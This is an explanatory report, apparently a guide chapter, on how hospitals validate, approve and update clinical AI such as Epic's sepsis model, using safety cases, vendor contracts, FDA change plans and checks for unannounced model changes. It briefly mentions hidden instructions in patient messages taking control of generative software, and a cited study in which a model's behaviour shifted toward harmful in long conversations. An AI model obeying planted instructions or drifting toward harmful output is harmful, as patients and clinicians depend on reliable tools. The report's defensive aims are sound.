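Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model updated its score every 15 minutes, and the researchers treated a score of 6 or more as an alert. They found an AUROC of 0.63.

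The model flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, missing the other 1,709 (67%). About 12% of the flagged stays were therefore sepsis cases. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients, so only about one flagged stay in 38 involved a patient whose treatment was late.

Much of the gap between the two AUROC figures came from definitions. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way partly predicts what clinicians have already noticed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful one. A hospital should therefore ask how a vendor defined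 the disease and its onset before relying on any accuracy figure.

Results from later studies of version 1 varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Chance explains almost none of the variation between sites, so that average is a poor guide to any one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

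Epic released version 2 in 2022, with the option of tuning it on a hospital's own past records. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters, setting the thresholds so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Source | Version | AUROC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 1 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 7% to 14% |
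| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 2 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 performed better at every site. Epic's own AUROC for it, 0.83 to 0.86, was about right this time, but a hospital could not have used Epic's figures to set the alert threshold. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, although both had tuned the model locally. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%.

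The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues left them out on Epic's advice. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they are counted as missed, the share of cases caught falls to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. An alert might have helped few of them, since they were already very ill on arrival, but a physician who is given the 60% figure should know that it excludes them.

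The study has other limits. It counted sepsis only in patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so it missed untreated cases. The alerts were live, so they may have prompted some of the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis. The study wasn't designed to measure whether fewer patients died.

Poor results don't necessarily end a system's use. Michigan switched off version 1 in 2020, a year before its researchers published their study. But all four health systems were using that version for live alerts when they moved to version 2. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used it.

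### How many hospitals test on their own patients

The most recent national figures on local testing are for 2024 and cover only predictive AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), reports that 71% of hospitals using predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% for bias. After launch, 58% had evaluated or monitored all or most of their models.

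When asked about testing for accuracy, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know", and only about 3% said they had tested none of their models. For bias, 21% didn't know. The chief information officer typically answered for the hospital, and should know if anyone does. If that officer can't say whether anyone tested a model, any testing probably played little part in the decision to use it.

A hospital that reported local testing may not have tested the system on its own data. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey also counted tests on data from the hospital's health system, so a rural hospital could say yes because of a test at a teaching hospital 200 miles away. Even under this broad definition, small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local testing. The survey also didn't cover what the tests found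 or whether a hospital ever stopped a system because of a poor result.

### England's safety case

England requires more paperwork than the United States. Its standard DCB0160 covers organisations that deploy health IT, and its companion, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. Under DCB0160, a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, assesses how the system could harm patients in that organisation and how staff will reduce the risk. The result is a safety case, which sets out the argument that the system is safe enough and the evidence for each step. The assessment covers the system's launch, updates and removal.

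One hazard would be that the sepsis alert fails to fire for a patient with sepsis. The safety case might include the argument that nurses' routine checks would still find that patient. It would then need evidence that nurses do the checks. This is more useful than recording on a form whether a fallback exists, because it shows which other hospital work the alert's safety depends on.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations must currently "have regard to" the standards. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, describes a stricter duty, calling the standard a legal requirement that an organisation must meet before deploying a tool. Changes in the law since July 2025 allow future versions of the standards to require compliance, including from IT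 suppliers.

The current version dates from 2018, and the official register, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), lists it as active. NHS England is reviewing it. All 11 focus groups NHS England held in 2025 wanted to keep mandatory requirements and identified gaps, including AI governance. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

Few organisations follow the standards fully. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. In the typical organisation, only 26% of digital tools had safety cases from both the manufacturer and the organisation itself. Across all the tools with data, 70% had neither. These figures cover every kind of digital health tool, and a tool without a safety case isn't necessarily dangerous. But according to BMJ Group, nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance. An American hospital with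 similar standards should count every quarter how many systems in routine use lack a complete promotion file.

### Accepting the remaining risk

Even a good system leaves some risk, and one person should accept it in writing. For the sepsis alert, that person is the chief medical officer, who would sign a statement such as "Each month this alert will miss about 20 of 100 patients with sepsis and send nurses to about 240 patients who do not have it." The statement should avoid phrases like "residual risk is low", which nobody can later show to be wrong. It should also expire, perhaps after a year, so that a new chief medical officer doesn't unknowingly inherit the risk.

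The vendor can't accept the risk of routine use on the hospital's behalf, and the system owner shouldn't, because the owner has usually spent months trying to make the system succeed. The quality and patient safety committee can advise against promotion, and its written objection would send the decision to the chief executive.

Some gaps in detection between patient groups justify a conditional approval. Suppose the six-month silent run included 60 sepsis cases among patients on chemotherapy and 540 among everyone else. The alert caught 36 of the 60 (60%) and 444 of the 540 (82%), or 80% overall. The gap is 22 points with a margin of error of about 13, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Chemotherapy can lower the white blood cell count, so a model that relies on a high count might well miss these patients.

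Switching the alert off for them would also lose the 36 correct warnings. A better approval would say:

- The alert may run on all wards, including for patients on chemotherapy.
- Nurses check patients on chemotherapy for sepsis every four hours, whether or not the alert fires.
- Training tells staff that silence from the alert means little for these patients.
- The analyst reports on the next 60 cases in this group within seven months.
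- If the alert catches fewer than 42 of them, or the report is late, IT hides its output for the group until the chief medical officer decides otherwise.

The last condition is important because without it, nothing happens when the deadline passes. Conditions suit gaps that more data or a temporary safeguard can close. They don't suit a missing owner, an unknown version or an untested fallback, because the hospital can fix these problems before promotion and needs them fixed by the first day.

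### Relying on another hospital's evidence

A hospital with ten sepsis cases a month can't repeat Michigan's study. It can use another hospital's evidence on accuracy if that hospital ran the same version with the same settings on similar patients. It needs to check that the patients are similar, because version 2 of Epic's model did worse at the two sites with only large specialist centres than at the two that included community or safety-net hospitals. The specialist centres had higher sepsis rates and longer hospital stays, and Wong and colleagues point to earlier evidence that sepsis rates and the complexity of patients' illnesses affect how well such models work. The small hospital should compare itself with the other hospital on both.

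England's rules sensibly let a manufacturer's safety case serve every customer but require each organisation to assess its own deployment. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* reports a similar call to balance central assessment with local risk management. Staff response, workload, training, the fallback drill and the owner always have to be local for the small hospital.

The small hospital should also check the borrowed accuracy figure against its own patients for three months, in which it would see about 30 sepsis cases. If the alert really catches 80% of cases, there is only a 3% chance that it will catch 19 or fewer of the 30, so a result that low should stop the promotion until someone explains it. An alert that really caught only 60% would still have about a 30% chance of catching 20 or more and passing the check, which is a reason to keep counting after promotion.

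Larger partners can do more. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Duke's sepsis model in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community setting, to see whether Duke's results would carry over.

Sharing a test is most attractive when it is hard to build but easy to repeat. Shah and colleagues needed 919 hours of clinicians' time to write and check the scoring criteria for Canvas Medical's note-writing agent, but testing each new version cost only about $3,600. Few small hospitals could spare those hours, though a group of 30 might.

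### Whether to demand a randomised trial

The best argument for a randomised trial is that an accurate alert may not benefit patients. At Michigan, most of the patients the alert caught were already receiving timely treatment. Comparing patients before and after launch can't fully settle whether an alert helps, because staffing, seasons and other sepsis programmes change at the same time.

Most hospitals can't run a trial large enough to detect a change in deaths. About 10% of the sepsis patients in Wong and colleagues' study died in hospital. If an alert cut that to 8%, a trial would need about 6,400 sepsis patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The invented hospital has 1,200 a year, so the trial would take more than five years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. Withholding the alert from half the patients would lead to about 12 more deaths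 a year if the benefit were real. If the alert didn't reduce deaths, using it without a trial would waste about 960 hours of nurses' time a year, at 15 minutes per alert, and might distract them from sicker patients.

Trials that measure an earlier outcome, such as how soon patients get antibiotics, are much more practical. To detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of sepsis patients who get antibiotics within three hours, the hospital would need about 700 patients, which would take seven months. Yasir Tarabichi, one of Wong's co-authors, led a randomised test of a sepsis warning system in an emergency department. The test was run as a quality improvement project and published in 2022. Patients got antibiotics sooner when the system warned clinicians and pharmacists. Faster antibiotics don't guarantee better survival. The hospital should also count how many patients without sepsis receive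 them.

Few newer tools have been tested in trials. Of the 78 studies of language models in Ferreira and Rosa's review, six were controlled trials and nine took place during real clinical use. A hospital that required a published trial for every tool would therefore reject nearly all the newer ones, including note-writing tools whose errors a clinician can correct before signing.

The evidence required for promotion should depend on what the system does. An insulin agent that changes doses by itself should be tested in a randomised trial somewhere before any hospital uses it routinely, because it can do serious harm and a silent run can't test the effects of its doses. For the sepsis alert, the hospital could draw lots for the order in which wards start. This takes little extra effort, since the wards can't all start on the same day anyway, and it makes the comparison between early and late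 wards fairer.

### A result that should block the sepsis alert

At the end of the pilot, the invented hospital's file might look like this.

| Evidence | Result | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 480 of 600 cases caught in time; 25% of alerts right | Acceptable |
| Calibration | Of patients with a predicted risk of 20% to 30%, 24% had sepsis | Acceptable |
| Patient groups | 60% caught among patients on chemotherapy, 82% among others | Acceptable with conditions |
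| Staff actions | Nurses assessed 81 of 96 flagged patients within 30 minutes | Acceptable |
| Patient outcomes | No serious harm linked to the alert; too few cases to show a benefit | Keep measuring as wards start |
| Workload | 15 minutes per alert, or 80 nursing hours a month at full scale | Acceptable if the chief nursing officer funds the hours |
| Fallback | Nurses completed 60% of routine sepsis checks, down from 90% before the pilot | **Blocks promotion** |
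| Training | 94% of nurses trained on the next wards, including temporary staff | Acceptable |
| Version, monitoring and owner | Recorded; monthly report; hospital-wide sepsis coordinator, with a deputy | Acceptable |

The sepsis alert met its target for nurses' response, so a sponsor would reasonably call the pilot a success. But nurses had begun to rely on the alert and skipped four in ten of their own sepsis checks. Those checks are the fallback procedure and the only protection for patients the alert misses.

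The alert misses 20 of the hospital's 100 sepsis patients each month. Suppose nurses find these patients promptly only if they do the scheduled check. They would find 18 of the 20 at the old rate of checking and 12 at the new rate, so six more patients a month would wait for treatment. During an outage, every sepsis patient would depend on the checks, and nurses would promptly find 60 out of every 100 instead of 90. The alert may still do more good than harm overall, but the pilot was too small to show it.

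Conditional approval would be a mistake here because it would spread the habit to every ward before anyone had shown how to reverse it. The chief medical officer should instead extend the pilot by six weeks. Ward managers would restore the checks. IT would switch the alert off for several shifts to see whether nurses can manage without it, while extra staff watch for sepsis. If nurses complete at least 90% of the checks both with and without the alert, it can go to the next wards.

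## Approving updates the vendor announces

When a hospital promotes an AI system, it approves one version with one set of settings. If the vendor replaces that version, the promotion file describes software that the hospital no longer runs. The vendor's changes determine how much of the evidence the hospital has to collect again.

### Seven kinds of change

Under the implementation guide from the Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC), the AI governance committee reviews material updates, such as retrained models, changed algorithms and significant upgrades to underlying software components. Routine patches need approval only from someone with delegated authority. A hospital that adopts the guide should follow these rules rather than the guide's responsibility table, which leaves updates to the chief information officer and the security officer.

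Two classes don't tell staff what to retest. The table below uses seven, for a clinical system in the high tier.

| Change | Who may approve it | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch that leaves the model alone | IT manager, with authority from the security officer | Logins, data feeds, settings and a quick run of the reference test set |
| Interface change, such as moving the alert to another screen | System owner | Whether nurses notice and understand it; response times for two weeks afterwards |
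| New threshold | Chief medical officer, with advice from nurse and physician leads | Cases caught and alerts per shift, overall and by patient group |
| Edited prompt | Chief medical officer, with advice from clinicians who use the tool | Reference test set, with several runs per case |
| Retrained model | Chief medical officer, after the AI subcommittee's review | Accuracy, calibration and patient groups, then a silent run beside the old version |
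| New base model | Chief medical officer, after review by the AI subcommittee, privacy officer and security officer | As for a retrained model, plus output format, resistance to attack and where patient data go |
| New intended use | Nobody, as an update; it needs a new proposal | Everything, starting with the risk tier |

For the insulin agent, the pharmacy and therapeutics committee would also review any change that could affect a dose. For the reminder texter, the chief information officer can approve most changes alone.

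If the hospital has stored the sepsis alert's scores, an analyst can retest the alert at a new threshold in an afternoon by working out how many cases it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised.

The effects of editing a prompt are easy to underestimate. Hu and Jiang's framework for AI-made patient videos treats edits to prompts and templates as changes, alongside changes to the model. In Shah and colleagues' tests of Canvas Medical's note-writing agent, the median score barely moved through the first four versions, but the 25th-percentile score ranged from 50% to 58.5%. A hospital that compared only medians would have missed the variation in the weaker notes. The team also generated ten notes for each case because the quality of a generative system's notes can vary between runs.

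A vendor may combine several changes in one release and call it a patch. The release should go through the approval its most serious change requires. For the sepsis alert, the reference test set can expose a wrong label. The alert always gives the same score for the same data, so a true security patch should leave every score in the set unchanged. If any score changes, the patch has affected the model, and the chief medical officer should decide whether to approve it.

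### From the vendor's notice to the way back

Suppose the vendor of the sepsis alert announces a retrained model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 days' notice for ordinary updates and 72 hours for urgent security patches. The release notes should cover what changed, the known risks, any effect on settings, connections and data handling, and the vendor's tests. The guide accepts that the vendor's testing may be enough for simple, low-risk software, but the sepsis alert needs testing beyond the vendor's.

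IT staff first install the update on a test copy, a separate installation that imitates the hospital's live connections. They check the data feeds and settings there, then run the reference test set through the old and new versions. A test copy requires money and staff time, so the guide recommends one mainly for critical systems, but it is probably worthwhile for any system that influences treatment.

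The HSCC tells hospitals to compare the new version's results with both the old version's and the vendor's published figures. If the new version catches more cases than the old one, patients are likely to benefit. If it still does much worse than the vendor reported, the installation may be faulty, perhaps because the new model expects a blood test that the hospital's data feed doesn't supply. The vendor may also have defined sepsis differently, as Epic did.

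The test cases should include recent patients, because the hospital's patient population may have changed since the silent run. The hospital should also ask whether the vendor trained the new model on any of the test patients, which would make the model look better than it is.

For a retrained model, running it silently beside the old version for a month adds about 100 sepsis cases to the evidence. The hospital can then release it in stages, with two wards using the new version for two weeks before the others. Those wards would see about 15 alerts and five sepsis cases, enough to notice that alerts are going to the wrong phone but far too few to measure accuracy.

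Updates can also reset a hospital's settings to the vendor's defaults, which the third-party guide describes as one of the most overlooked problems with outside AI. The sepsis alert might return to a threshold the hospital rejected a year earlier. The guide warns that there will be a gap between the update and when IT restores the settings. Until then, IT can hide the alert's output while nurses rely on their routine checks. IT should then confirm the version, threshold, access controls and monitoring before staff see another alert.

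Before the release, IT must save a copy of the old set-up, practise restoring it on the test copy of the system and write down which results would require a return to the old version. The system owner should be able to order that return without a meeting, since the hospital has already approved the old version. The restored version still needs a short retest because other software may have changed in the meantime.

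### Changes the FDA has agreed to in advance

The maker of an AI-enabled medical device normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the maker describes future changes in its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

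The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for a plan with three parts: a description of each planned change; the maker's method for developing, testing and releasing it, including the results it must achieve; and an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the maker will reduce the risks. The current edition (2025) keeps this structure. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a change outside the plan, or one that fails the plan's own criteria, still needs a new submission.

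These plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), 15 of them in radiology. Without a plan, a maker may still make smaller changes without a submission and record them in its own files. Software that isn't a medical device, like the texter, falls outside the scheme.

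According to Healthcare Dive, the labelling should explain that the device has a plan, that users may have to install updates and that performance may change. The law also lets the FDA require makers to notify users if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. Neither measure guarantees that hospitals will hear about each update in advance. The maker also has to specify whether changes will be automatic and whether they will differ between hospitals, so a hospital should ask for both answers. If the model adapts to each site, good results at one hospital are weak evidence of how well the version at another works.

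The company IMVARIA recently updated Fibresolve under the device's plan. Fibresolve reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), the developers' own study, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, and version 1 identified 34. Version 2 correctly cleared 191 of the 217 others, and version 1 cleared 188.

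The plan required version 2 to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. Version 2 easily met this test, since the study's margin of error allowed for a loss of at most about one point in sensitivity. But the same rule could permit a real decline in another product. The maker of a sepsis alert could release a version that seemed to catch five fewer of every 100 patients with sepsis, as long as its tests ruled out a loss of ten. At the invented hospital, that would mean about five more missed cases a month.

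The study's patients came from two centres, and 85.7% were White. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe their results for smaller groups as exploratory, so a hospital with a different population would have to examine results from its own patients. When the breathing measurement is missing, Fibresolve still uses the version 1 model, as it did for 29 of the 300 patients. A hospital whose record system never sends that measurement would install version 2 and get version 1 results for every patient.

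FDA authorisation of a maker's plan for changes allows the maker to offer a change. It can't show that the change is an improvement for a particular hospital, which still has to compare the old and new versions on its own patients.

### When the average improves but one group loses

The hypothetical hospital runs the sepsis vendor's retrained model on the 600 sepsis cases from its silent run. About one alert in four is correct, as before.

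| Patients | Cases | Old version caught | New version caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| On chemotherapy | 60 | 36 (60%) | 30 (50%) |
| All others | 540 | 444 (82%) | 468 (87%) |
| Total | 600 | 480 (80%) | 498 (83%) |

Because both versions saw the same patients, only the cases on which they disagree matter. If only the new version caught b cases and only the old version caught c, then among n cases

change = (b − c) / n

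margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose the new version caught 40 cases that the old one missed, and missed 22 that the old one caught. The improvement is 18 cases out of 600, or 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. The gain is probably real. If the hospital had tested each version on a different set of 600 cases, the margin would have been about 4.4 points and the result would have been unclear.

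For patients on chemotherapy, suppose the new version gained two cases and lost eight. That is a net loss of 10 points with a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true loss could be anywhere from about zero to about 20 points. If the two versions were equally good for these patients, chance would produce a result at least this bad about 5% of the time.

The HSCC says a material decline in any measure should halt the release and trigger a formal review, but it leaves the hospital to define "material". The hospital should do this before it sees the results. A limit of a 5-point decline for any named group would stop this update. Because the groups are so small, it would also stop some harmless updates. If the old and new versions were equally good and disagreed on ten of the 60 cases, the limit would stop the update about one time in six. This seems acceptable, since a false stop delays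 an update by only a few weeks.

Over a year, the new version would catch sepsis in 48 more patients in the larger group but in 12 fewer patients on chemotherapy. A sponsor could fairly argue that refusing it means missing 36 more cases overall. But the patients who would be worse off are those the alert already serves worst, and chemotherapy can leave them with little defence against infection.

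The best solution is to use the old version for patients on chemotherapy and the new one for everyone else. The alert would then catch 1,008 cases a year, compared with 996 for the new version alone and 960 for the old. Fibresolve already sends different patients to different models, so this is technically realistic, though the sepsis vendor may refuse to support two versions. The hospital could then test a lower threshold for patients on chemotherapy and count the extra false alarms.

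If neither option works, the chief medical officer should defer the update for up to three months while the vendor looks for a correction. The deferral needs an end date because each month the hospital would miss about three cases that the new version would have caught. After that, the new version might be acceptable if the hospital could show that nurses' four-hourly checks find the chemotherapy patients the alert misses.

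### Contract terms that make refusal possible

The chief medical officer can defer an update only if the vendor has agreed to allow this. For small hospitals, the HSCC's minimum contract terms include notice of updates, change logs, and the ability to defer or reverse material changes. The HSCC adds reports on performance and bias testing for medium-sized hospitals, and a written division of responsibility for testing updates for large ones.

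The HSCC's two guides contain sample wording, but some of it leaves gaps. The notice clause below comes from the implementation guide and the other three from the third-party guide.

| Sample term | Gap | Better term |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor needs approval to change the model's architecture, default security settings, data processing or connections | A retrained model with the same architecture, a new threshold or an edited prompt might not count | List each kind of change that needs approval |
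| The vendor gives notice "within 30 days of" material changes to its suppliers' components | The notice could arrive after the change | At least 30 days before the change |
| The hospital may delay or reject updates "that do not meet validation criteria" | A hospital with no written criteria, or no time to test, may have no grounds to refuse | Attach the criteria and allow a deferral for testing |
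| The vendor supports a return to the old version if performance declines | An average could improve while one group loses | Include a decline in any named patient group |

Another sample clause requires the hospital's approval before the vendor changes the outside AI services that process patient data. This would cover a switch from one base-model company to another, but it might not cover a newer model from the same company, which could change the output just as much. Canvas also tried using smaller models for the simpler steps in its note-writing agent. Shah and colleagues estimate that this cut costs by 20% to 30% without measurably lowering quality, but a vendor should still tell the hospital about any change it makes to save money.

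Thirty days' notice is too short for a retrained model. Installing the test copy and running the stored cases might take two weeks, the silent run another month, and the subcommittee's next meeting could be several weeks later. A hospital therefore needs about 90 days' notice, or the right to defer the update for that long.

Many vendors will resist these terms, especially those that run one version for all their customers. A small hospital alone has little chance of changing a large vendor's standard contract, but it may succeed by joining a larger health system or a purchasing group. If the vendor still refuses, the hospital should at least get advance notice of updates and the ability to switch the tool off, and it should count being unable to return to the previous version as a risk when deciding whether to buy.

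### The workload of frequent updates

AI systems get updates more often than traditional software, according to the HSCC's third-party guide, and the updates may have larger effects. A committee that meets once a month can quickly fall behind.

If the hospital has 12 products built on base models, and each product's model changes once a quarter, the AI subcommittee would have 48 changes to review a year, or four at each monthly meeting. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take an hour of every meeting, in addition to any time spent on new proposals.

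Software can do most of the testing. Shah and colleagues' seven versions produced about 57,000 notes, far too many for clinicians to read, so software scored them against criteria clinicians had written. At $3,600 a version, quarterly retests of one product would cost about $14,400 a year, and retests of all 12 about $173,000 if the others cost the same. Hospitals that use the same product could share this cost. Clinicians would still have to read the worst notes and keep the criteria up to date.

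The subcommittee can also let the system owner accept a new model for a low-tier writing tool if the tool passes its automatic tests, and report the change afterwards. For tools that influence treatment, the hospital could ask vendors to combine model changes into two releases a year. This reduces the number of reviews, but it makes a fault harder to trace because several changes arrive together.

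### Holding a version or accepting updates promptly

Some hospitals may prefer to avoid this work by keeping the version they tested. The best reason is that the evidence from the silent run and pilot still applies to the system in use. Staff also learn a version's tendencies, such as missing sepsis after surgery. If the system harms a patient, investigators can rerun the same version to see what it does. The HSCC recommends keeping every version's model, settings and prompts for this purpose. When the vendor hosts the model, the contract has to require the vendor to keep it.

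But a hospital that stays on one version also keeps that version's faults. When Canvas's agent confused patients with their relatives, the company rewrote the prompt and changed its speech-recognition provider, and complaints about it fell. A hospital that had refused every update would have kept the error. Many organisations were still using version 1 of Epic's sepsis model three years after the better version 2 came out. Some may have had good reasons, but a hospital can also keep an old version because nobody has scheduled a decision.

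Security is the strongest argument for installing updates quickly. An attacker can study a published fix to find the weakness in systems that lack it, so waiting three months for a clinical review could be dangerous. Vendors can avoid much of this conflict between speed and review by releasing security fixes separately from model changes, so that the hospital can install a fix within days and keep the model it has tested. This doesn't always work for generative systems, because a fix that stops hidden instructions in a patient's message from controlling the software may itself be a new prompt, which could also change ordinary answers. In that case, the hospital should run the reference test set the same day and let the chief medical officer and the security officer weigh any decline in the results against the threat.

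A hospital may also have no choice about whether to accept a change. The HSCC's third-party guide warns that a base-model company can withdraw a model that a vendor depends on, forcing an urgent move to another. The guide recommends 12 to 18 months' notice before a vendor ends a product, but the vendor may not get that much warning from its own supplier. The hospital should record the planned withdrawal date of each base model, where one exists, and ask the vendor for a test copy of the replacement at least three months before that date.

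For clinical systems, the most sensible policy is to install security fixes quickly, keep the model unchanged between scheduled reviews, and require a decision on each new version within six months. A version that corrects a known danger to patients should be reviewed first. If the old version becomes unavailable before the new one has passed its tests, the hospital should switch to the fallback procedure rather than accept the new one.

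## Finding and handling model changes nobody announced

A hospital can't review an update it doesn't know about. It may not hear about changes made by another company, changes the vendor considers too small to mention, or changes in equipment nobody thinks of as part of the AI system. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that such changes can alter a product's behavior without any visible change to the product's own code.

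### Upgrades made in the cloud

The base model behind a note-writing tool or agent often runs on a cloud company's computers. Microsoft, whose cloud service offers OpenAI's models, lets each customer choose when a model version changes.

| Customer's setting | What happens | Effect on a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade when a new default version appears | The model changes automatically | The product can change overnight |
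| Upgrade when the current version expires | The model stays the same until Microsoft retires it, then changes automatically | The product changes later, but still automatically |
| No automatic upgrade | The model stays the same until Microsoft retires it, then stops answering | The product fails unless someone has moved it to a newer version |

In Microsoft's example, a product using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o switches automatically to the November 2024 version. The third setting is the safest for a clinical product, as long as someone plans for the retirement date.

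Microsoft emails its retirement notices to the people who own or manage the cloud account. That account usually belongs to the vendor, in which case the hospital won't receive them. In an older edition of its documentation, Microsoft promises at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. A vendor with only two weeks' notice couldn't give the hospital the 30 days that the HSCC recommends, even if it forwarded the email the same day. Microsoft upgrades all preview models, which are early releases, without giving vendors a choice, and advises customers not to use them in production.

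Some vendors let the cloud service pick a model for each request. Microsoft's model router does this, and InfoQ (2026) reported that the router's default list had gained two models and lost four without a new version number. A vendor can restrict the router to models it has tested, which excludes new models until someone adds them. Most teams probably haven't changed this setting, according to InfoQ.

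Keeping the same model name offers only partial protection. Some names point to the provider's latest version. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 under one such name two months apart. By the second test, long conversations showed the opposite balance between harmful and helpful behavior. Other names refer to a fixed version. Anthropic states that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) nevertheless found that one component of a model's bias had halved under the same identifier, while a related component hadn't changed. The paper points to the software that serves the model, which customers can't hold constant.

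*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives the best estimate of how often models change without notice. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. For more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (each an access point to one model at one provider) and recorded the probabilities for the start of the reply. A sudden, lasting shift suggested that something had changed. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a hospital with 12 products built on base models would face about ten unannounced changes a year.

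The rate varied widely, so the hospital's actual number could be much lower. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints and two changes across the four endpoints run by Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Of the 37 changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No provider confirmed a change, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of the 37 may have made no difference to users.

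### New suppliers and new features

A vendor can also replace one of its suppliers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council describes a clinical product that depends on five companies: the vendor, the base-model company, a cloud host, a firm that processed the data for further training, and one that connects the product to hospital systems. Replacing a supplier may improve the product, as seems to have happened when Canvas Medical switched speech-recognition providers. But prompts written for one model may not suit another. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026) describes prompts that worked with GPT-4o but needed more tuning, or didn't work as expected, with GPT-5.

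New features can appear in software that staff already use. In July 2026 OpenAI began releasing Health in ChatGPT broadly in the US. The feature turns on automatically when the chatbot detects a question about the user's own health. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, submitted 50 patients' questions to the chatbot. The feature activated for 42 of them, and the other eight concerned someone else's health. Two staff members could therefore unknowingly use different versions of the same chatbot, depending on how they phrased a question.

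Under the University of Nebraska Medical Center's policy, AI inside approved software is governed like any other AI. A new model or capability "may require" further review, but the policy doesn't specify who decides. A firmer rule would keep every new feature off until someone has reviewed it, as with any other unlisted system. Where the software doesn't allow new features to be kept off, IT should at least read the release notes for the record system and other large platforms each month.

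### Changes in scanners and laboratories

An AI system's results can also change when the equipment that supplies its data changes. Researchers in north-east Scotland ran a commercial AI tool on stored mammograms from a breast-screening service. The AI stayed the same, but four of the service's mammography units received a software upgrade at different times. The AI would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month for further tests with the old scanner software, and 24% to 39% with the new software.

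The upgrade almost certainly caused the change, because the AI's recall rate jumped at each unit when that unit got the new software, while human readers' recall rates for the same images barely changed. No women were harmed, because the AI wasn't in clinical use. The vendor corrected the problem by setting a separate threshold for each version of the scanner software, which brought the overall recall rate down to 13%.

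*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with Google's mammography AI. It recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those on an older one. The two groups may also have differed, so this comparison is weaker than the Scottish one. The team, which included Google staff, then ran the AI silently at 12 London sites in 2023, with a threshold based on images from 2016. In about the first two weeks, the AI's recall rate was 11% to 12%, compared with 4% to 5% for the first human reader, and the team had to change the threshold.

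Laboratories can cause the same problem for the sepsis alert. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* lists new analyzers, test methods, reference ranges and report formats among the local changes that can make an earlier evaluation invalid. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* adds another, a new batch of the chemicals used in a test. The laboratory knows about all these changes in advance but may not know that the sepsis alert uses the affected results. The hospital should list each AI system's data sources and have the laboratory and imaging departments tell the system's owner before changing any of its sources.

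### How much clinical answers change

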